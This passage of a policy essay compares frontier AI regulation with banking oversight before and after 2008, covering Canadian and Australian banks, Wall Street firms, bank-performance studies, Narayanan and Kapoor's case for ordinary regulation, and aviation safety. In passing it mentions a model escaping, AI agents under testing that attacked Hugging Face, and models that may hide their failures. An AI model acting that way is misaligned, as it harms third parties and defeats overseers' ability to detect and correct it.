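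Mendonca and Baily want stress tests for a different purpose, because they worry about banks that depend on a few AI suppliers. Those banks would have to show that they could survive the loss of a major cloud company or a widely used model. Instead of holding capital, important AI suppliers would need backup systems, and their customers would need a real alternative. Mendonca and Baily admit that none of the bank reforms translates directly. Their proposal would not stop a model from escaping, but it could help afterwards, because officials will hesitate to shut down a dangerous model if hospitals and banks cannot work without it.

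The strongest objection, which Mehta raises, is that numbers copied from banking could make AI regulation look rigorous while resting on guesses, and that this false assurance could be worse than admitting ignorance. Mehta replies that the scores are provisional, and that exercises would show whether they predict anything before regulators relied on them. That is a good reason to run a trial, but it would not be enough once a score decided whether a company could release a product, because the company would then have the same reason as the German banks to skew its estimates.

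A powerful regulator could also misuse companies' safety reports. Mehta suggests that a government might use them to spy on companies' technology or punish companies it dislikes. Mehta would therefore limit by law what officials can do with the data and make the system expire unless legislators renew it. The expiry date would protect companies from a hostile government, but it would also give the industry a regular opportunity to lobby for weaker rules, which would be most dangerous in a year when nothing had gone wrong.

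## Countries and banks that avoided the worst

Canada's Bank Act has long had an expiry date of the kind Mehta proposes. It lapses unless Parliament renews it, so Parliament reviewed it about every ten years for most of its history and has done so about every five since 1992. Each review gives banks a chance to lobby for a weaker law, yet no Canadian bank failed in 2008. Australia's banks also survived, as did some on Wall Street. These exceptions suggest that oversight can work despite competition.

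### Why no Canadian bank failed

In *Why Didn't Canada Have a Banking Crisis in 2008?* (2011), the economic historians Michael Bordo, Angela Redish and Hugh Rockoff trace the different outcomes in Canada and the United States to the nineteenth century. Canada's national government controlled banking from 1867 and chartered a small number of banks with branches across the country. American states chartered their own banks and mostly stopped them from building branch networks, so the United States had thousands of small banks. Large borrowers turned to the securities markets instead. Investment banks and, later, money-market funds grew up around those markets, mostly outside the reach of bank supervisors.

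After a 1987 change in the law, Canadian banks bought most of the country's big securities firms, and they also made most of its mortgages. One agency, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, therefore supervised activities that several American regulators divided among themselves or overlooked.

The agency limited a bank's total assets to 20 times its capital, or up to 23 times with special permission. At 20 times, a 5 per cent fall in the value of a bank's assets would use up its capital, compared with a fall of little more than 3 per cent at Lehman. The limit ignored risk weights, so buying triple-A securities did not allow a bank to hold more assets. Some long-term debt counted as capital, which made the limit somewhat weaker than it sounds.

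Canadian banks securitised much less than American ones and kept most of their mortgages. Borrowers with small deposits had to buy insurance, mainly from a government-owned company, which could refuse to insure loans that did not meet its standards. That power resembles the influence that Bubb and Kaufman think Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had over American lenders in the 1990s.

Canada did not escape the crisis entirely. About C$32 billion of asset-backed commercial paper, sold mostly by firms other than the big banks, froze in August 2007. CIBC, a large bank, lost about C$2 billion in its 2008 financial year, largely because of American mortgages. The government also bought C$69 billion of insured mortgages from lenders to keep them supplied with cash, but no Canadian bank needed it to cover losses.

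### What Australia adds

Australia is a useful second case because its rules were different. It had no fixed limit on leverage, and its bank supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), preferred broad principles to detailed rules. APRA said in a speech that it had far fewer regulations than American agencies. But in 2004 it sharply raised capital charges for "low-doc" loans, which were made to borrowers with little proof of income. Three years earlier, American regulators had cut the capital that banks needed to hold against triple-A securities built from such loans.

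A contributor to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *RBA Annual Conference* (2011) listed other explanations, including a small shadow banking sector and fresh memories of the 2001 collapse of the insurer HIH. Another was the "four pillars" policy, which stops the four largest banks from merging with one another. The contributor thought this policy had made the big banks valuable enough to discourage them from taking risks, which is Keeley's argument about banks with a lot to lose. The contributor found all of these explanations plausible but thought supervision deserved more of the credit.

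Luck and public support also helped. Actuarial Eye's *China's economy was one protection for Australia agains the GFC* (2009) noted that taxpayers bought no shares in Australian banks, but that the government guaranteed deposits and the Chinese economy supported Australia's. Fewer than 1 per cent of Australian households with mortgages owed more than their homes were worth, compared with 23 per cent in the United States. Good lending may have helped keep that figure low, but because Australian house prices did not fall as far as American ones, nobody knows how Australian banks would have coped with such a fall.

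MacroBusiness' *RBA restates GFC myths* (2014) objects to the official account for another reason, which is that BankWest, a smaller bank, had to be sold very cheaply. But BankWest belonged to the British bank HBOS, which was itself close to collapse, so the sale is weaker evidence about Australian supervision than the article suggests.

Some of the features that people credit for Canada's success were also present in countries that did badly.

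| Country | One main bank supervisor | A few banks dominate | Fixed limit on leverage | Outcome in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | No failures; help with funding |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | No | No large failures; guarantees |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | No | Huge rescues of RBS and HBOS |
| Iceland | Yes | Yes | No | All three big banks failed |
| United States | No | Less so | For commercial banks only | Many failures and rescues |

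A single supervisor and a concentrated industry were clearly not enough to protect banks. A leverage limit was not enough either, since Citigroup had one and kept much of its risk in separate companies that the limit did not cover. How the supervisor used its powers probably mattered more, although that is easy to say in hindsight. In 2008 many people also admired Spain's central bank for making banks build up reserves in good years, but four years later Spain needed a European rescue for its savings banks.

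Canada and Australia are also imperfect tests of whether oversight can withstand competition, because their big banks had protected home markets. Having few firms doesn't guarantee restrained competition. RBS ruined itself partly by outbidding Barclays for the Dutch bank ABN Amro in 2007. Frontier AI developers behave more like RBS and Barclays than like Canadian banks.

### Two Wall Street banks that stepped back

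Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase faced the same competitors as Citigroup and Lehman, so they are better evidence about competitive pressure.

Goldman valued its holdings at market prices every day, and staff independent of the traders checked the values. In December 2006 its mortgage desk lost money several days in a row. The losses were small, but the chief financial officer, David Viniar, met with the traders and risk managers, and they decided to reduce the firm's exposure. During 2007 Goldman went further and bet heavily on a fall in the mortgage market. UBS counted the safest-looking tranches as riskless, so nobody reading its reports had a reason to call such a meeting.

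Goldman protected itself by passing the risk to others. It sold mortgage securities to clients while betting against the mortgage market, and it bought insurance from AIG, which then needed a government rescue. Regulators could not have made every bank copy Goldman in 2007, because the banks could not all have sold at once. Goldman also took $10 billion of public capital in 2008, so its caution did not fully protect it from everyone else's mistakes.

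JPMorgan did more to avoid the risk. According to a 2008 article in Fortune, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told the head of its securitisation business in October 2006 to start selling subprime holdings, after reports showed that borrowers were falling behind on payments. The bank had also mostly avoided building mortgage CDOs, because its staff could not see how to make a profit after covering the risk of the senior tranches they would have to keep.

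In 2006, highly rated securitisation tranches made up 5.68 per cent of Citigroup's assets, 1.88 per cent of Bank of America's and 0.69 per cent of JPMorgan's, according to *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis* (Stulz, 2012). The median American bank held only 0.2 per cent. If such tranches lost half their value, Citigroup would lose 2.8 per cent of its assets and JPMorgan about 0.3 per cent.

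Prince's claim that no bank could withdraw alone was about buyout lending. In mortgages, JPMorgan, a direct rival, did hold back. It gave up fees and fell behind in the rankings of CDO underwriters, but Dimon kept his job. JPMorgan could do this because it had many other businesses. New Century, which had no other business, could not have. An AI developer that depends on sales of its best model is closer to New Century, while Google, with its other businesses, can more easily wait.

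Good judgement about one danger may not carry over to the next. In early 2012 a JPMorgan trading unit in London adopted a new value-at-risk model that roughly halved its reported risk, and then lost more than $6 billion. But banks seem to have lasting habits. Stulz reports that for each percentage point a large bank's shares had fallen in the 1998 financial crisis, they tended to fall another percentage point in 2007 and 2008.

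### A comparison of 164 banks

Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz collected data on banks that had more than $50 billion of assets at the end of 2006, and asked which of the banks' characteristics at that date predicted how their shares would perform from July 2007 to December 2008. Todesco's *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis* summarises the published results for 164 banks in 32 countries. The average bank lost 52 per cent of its share value. A $100 investment shrank to about $15 in the worst-performing quarter of banks and to about $85 in the best.

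The banks that did worst in the crisis had an average return of 39 per cent in 2006, compared with 26 per cent for the later survivors. The survivors had more capital and relied more on deposits, which are less prone to runs because they are insured.

Two findings fit poorly with popular explanations of the crisis, and the first concerns bank boards. *The credit crisis around the globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) scored boards on features that investors' advisers recommend, such as independent directors and transparent committees. Banks with higher scores did significantly worse, and they had been no less risky beforehand. This is probably because such boards served shareholders, who liked what the risky businesses were earning before the crisis. The finding suggests that making directors more independent of managers will not make a company safer if the owners also want the risk. The same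 doubt applies to the board committees in the White House accord.

*Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) compared banks' performance with four indices of regulation, which measured supervisors' legal powers, their independence, how strictly they checked what counted as capital, and how far the law kept banks out of businesses such as securities, insurance and property. Only the restrictions on business were reliably linked to better performance. Beltratti and Stulz suggest that even this link may have been luck, because the restricted banks had looked no safer in 2006 and had missed the chance to enter businesses that later did badly. However, the usual measures of risk in 2006 predicted little of what followed, so banks that looked equally risky may not have been.

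An earlier version of the study, *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2009), covered 98 banks in 20 countries and found that strict oversight of capital was also associated with better returns. That result did not hold in the larger sample. Even in the earlier version, variables describing national rules and institutions explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in returns. A model using the banks' own characteristics and fixed differences between countries explained about 52 per cent, of which country differences alone could explain 19 percentage points.

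Poor shareholder returns don't show that regulation is useless, because a good supervisor may hurt shareholders. In the 2009 version, returns were lower where supervisors had more power. In a subset of 41 banks, powerful supervisors seemed to make banks raise more capital for a given loss, which hurts existing owners but benefits everyone else.

The indices also measure what regulators were allowed to do, so an active supervisor and a passive one could have the same score, as Beltratti and Stulz acknowledge. APRA became strict largely by choice, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that American regulators left strong powers unused. The study is compatible with both, but it is more discouraging for anyone who expects a new AI law to work mainly because it grants strong powers.

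### How mature was American oversight?

American banking oversight was old and well staffed, but it had large gaps, some of them recent and deliberate. The pessimistic argument, however, starts from the claim that banking had mature oversight.

In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether privately traded derivatives needed more regulation. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC publicly opposed her. Two years later Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation by her agency or the SEC. By the end of 2007 AIG had used contracts of this kind to promise to cover losses on roughly $78 billion of CDOs, and no regulator required it to hold reserves against these promises.

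The Office of Thrift Supervision supervised AIG as a whole because AIG owned a savings bank. It also supervised Washington Mutual and, from March 2007, Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, which had changed its legal status and thereby its regulator. The office was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone paid more than a tenth of them, so the office had much the same reason to please those firms as a rating agency has to please its customers. The federal government also resisted states that tried to fill the gaps. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency declared that state laws against predatory lending did not bind national banks.

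These gaps weaken the claim that 2008 shows what competition does to good regulation, because much of the worst lending and insuring happened where there was little of it. But Citigroup had resident examiners and could not easily escape their supervision, and several European banks failed under regulators they had not chosen. Firms also lobbied for some of the gaps and moved business into others. Competition can undermine a system of rules this way without anyone breaking one. AI companies have a similar opportunity with the models they use internally, which most laws cover much less than the models they release.

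### The case for ordinary regulation of AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that familiar kinds of regulation can handle AI. They accept that companies may neglect safety as they race one another, but say this has happened many times before. Steamboat owners, mining companies, meatpackers, garment factories and early airlines all neglected safety, and much of the harm fell on customers and workers, who could not easily judge the danger. In their account, each race ended when regulation made companies bear the consequences of the harm they caused. Governments can do that through inspections and standards, liability after an accident, or labels showing which products are safe.

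Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is the self-driving car. Waymo was cautious and now leads the market. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a reputation for carelessness. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and then closed. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes. Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, but losing a licence could plausibly ruin a careless firm.

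Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a case where this did not work. TikTok pushed other social media companies to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and regulators did little. A car crash has an obvious location and usually an identifiable cause, whereas researchers still argue about what social media does to people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. The harm from mortgage lending before 2008 was similarly hard to trace, because a careless loan had usually changed hands several times before it went bad.

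Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the possible harm is larger than the company. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion a year, so a precaution that costs $5 billion a year and removes the risk is well worth buying. But the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion a year, and it will not pay for the precaution. This problem mattered much less for steamboats, because their explosions did far less damage. Ramakrishnan (2026), a law article, goes further and calls liability alone partly perverse for frontier AI, because society depends heavily on developers to discover the dangers, and a company that searches hard for a flaw may create evidence that a court later uses against it. Ramakrishnan favours rules that apply before any harm occurs,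 enforced by government bodies or neutral experts.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misbehaviour by an AI system a speculative risk. They argue that organisations give a system more responsibility only after it has proved reliable in less important work, so one that behaves dangerously would fail early. This describes well how a hospital or an airline buys software, but it fits AI developers less well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had not proved reliable in smaller tasks, because OpenAI was still testing them. They also say they worry less about races to develop AI than about races to deploy it, while most of the pessimists' argument is about development.

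Their later work keeps the main thesis but adds conditions. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) argues against restricting what developers can release, because openly available models follow the best ones within months and a restriction would gain little time. They would use that time to strengthen defences, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They cite as a precedent software that searches automatically for security flaws, which has outperformed people for years. Attackers could use it freely, but defenders gained more from it. They admit that the early internet was painful, that AI may again favour attackers for a time, and that the American government is not good at the patient, cooperative policymaking their plan needs.

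That admission matters because any comparison of ordinary regulation with the alternatives has to consider how governments would carry out that regulation. A month later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in a way that had all the features Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. The action was precautionary, restricted a company instead of the people who might misuse its models, and bypassed Congress.

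In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI that improves itself. In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This speedup is not such a discontinuity, but it concerns the same process.

### How long good rules take

Pessimists can reply that Canada's success took more than a century. Canada first appointed an inspector of banks in 1925, two years after the Home Bank failed, and created its present supervisor in 1987, two years after two western banks failed. The older races that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also ended slowly. Steamboat boilers had been exploding for decades when Congress passed its first safety law in 1838. That law did little, and Congress didn't pass an effective one until 1852. Garment workers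 got serious fire rules only after 146 people died in a New York factory fire in 1911.

Australia is a more hopeful example. Its bank regulator, APRA, opened in 1998, failed embarrassingly when the insurer HIH collapsed in 2001, and by 2004 was requiring banks to hold more capital against low-doc loans. A new agency can therefore become useful within about six years if it survives an early failure. Six years is still a long time in AI. At the end of 2020, the best-known language model was GPT-3, which could write short passages of code but could not work on its own as an agent.

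Narayanan and Kapoor answer that regulators need to keep up with the adoption of AI for important work, which is much slower than AI research. They said rapid adoption could defeat regulators, but in 2025 they had seen no example of it in consequential tasks. AI research itself now looks like an example, because developers can use their own models for it almost immediately and without a regulator's approval.

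The two sides also draw opposite lessons about who should regulate. Canada seems to favour one strong agency, while Narayanan and Kapoor want many, ideally in competition. A simple calculation suggests when each is right. Suppose three regulators would catch 30, 50 and 70 per cent of dangerous practices. If all three inspect every company and their mistakes are independent, a practice escapes only when all of them miss it:

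0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%

In this example, the regulators together catch almost 90 per cent of problems, but only 30 per cent if each company can choose its regulator and picks the weakest. America before 2008 let too many financial companies choose their regulator. Several overlapping AI regulators could be safer than one if each company had to satisfy all of them.

### Is 2008 a hand-picked case?

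People who fear an AI race have an obvious reason to compare it to the financial crisis, but someone with the opposite view could choose commercial aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, with thin profits and constant pressure to cut costs, and many have gone bankrupt. The United States stopped controlling their fares and routes in 1978 but kept its safety rules, and flying kept getting safer. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) calculates that the worldwide risk of death fell by more than 97 per cent, from about one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22.

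Aviation has had a failure much like those in banking. Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX to compete with an Airbus model, and the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The response differed from the one in banking, because regulators around the world grounded the plane within days of the second crash, and American airlines could not fly it again for about 20 months.

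| | Commercial aviation | American mortgages before 2008 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon people notice a failure | Immediately | After months or years | Varies; a model may hide it |
| Who investigates | An independent public body | Mainly the firms, until they collapsed | Developers and the evaluators they admit |
| Can a regulator stop the product? | Yes, and it does | Yes, but it rarely did | In some places, with little practice |
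| Worst plausible single accident | Hundreds of deaths | A deep recession | Disputed |

AI developers could adopt most of what protects air passengers, including an independent investigator and a routine way to withdraw a product. They would find it harder to learn as aviation engineers did, from each of a long series of visible, limited accidents.

Choosing cases by their outcome biases the comparison, whether the case is aviation, which turned out well, or mortgages, which turned out badly. Suppose 90 of 100 industries are highly competitive, and a tenth of both the competitive industries and the rest suffer a disaster. Nine of the ten disasters will be in competitive industries. Anyone who studies only the disasters will find competition in nearly all of them, even though it has no effect on the disaster rate in this example.

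A fair comparison would choose cases for their similarity to AI development, before looking at how they ended. It would include industries where firms compete hard, outsiders cannot easily judge the product, regulators depend on the firms for information, and much of the harm falls on other people. Pharmaceuticals, nuclear power, offshore drilling, chemical manufacturing and social media would probably qualify, along with banking and airlines. Researchers would have to define failure in advance, and count the harm done while regulators were still learning as well as the final result. They would also need to avoid counting one event many times. Banks in a dozen countries failed in 2008, but many held the same American mortgages, so their failures amount to far fewer than a dozen independent tests.

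Even a fair list would mostly contain industries whose accidents left the rest of society able to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is "no useful reference class" for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. If they are right, nobody can estimate that probability from the record of steamboats, airlines or American banks. History can still show which rules have restrained competing firms, and for that purpose the record of Canadian banks and American airlines is at least as relevant as that of Lehman Brothers.
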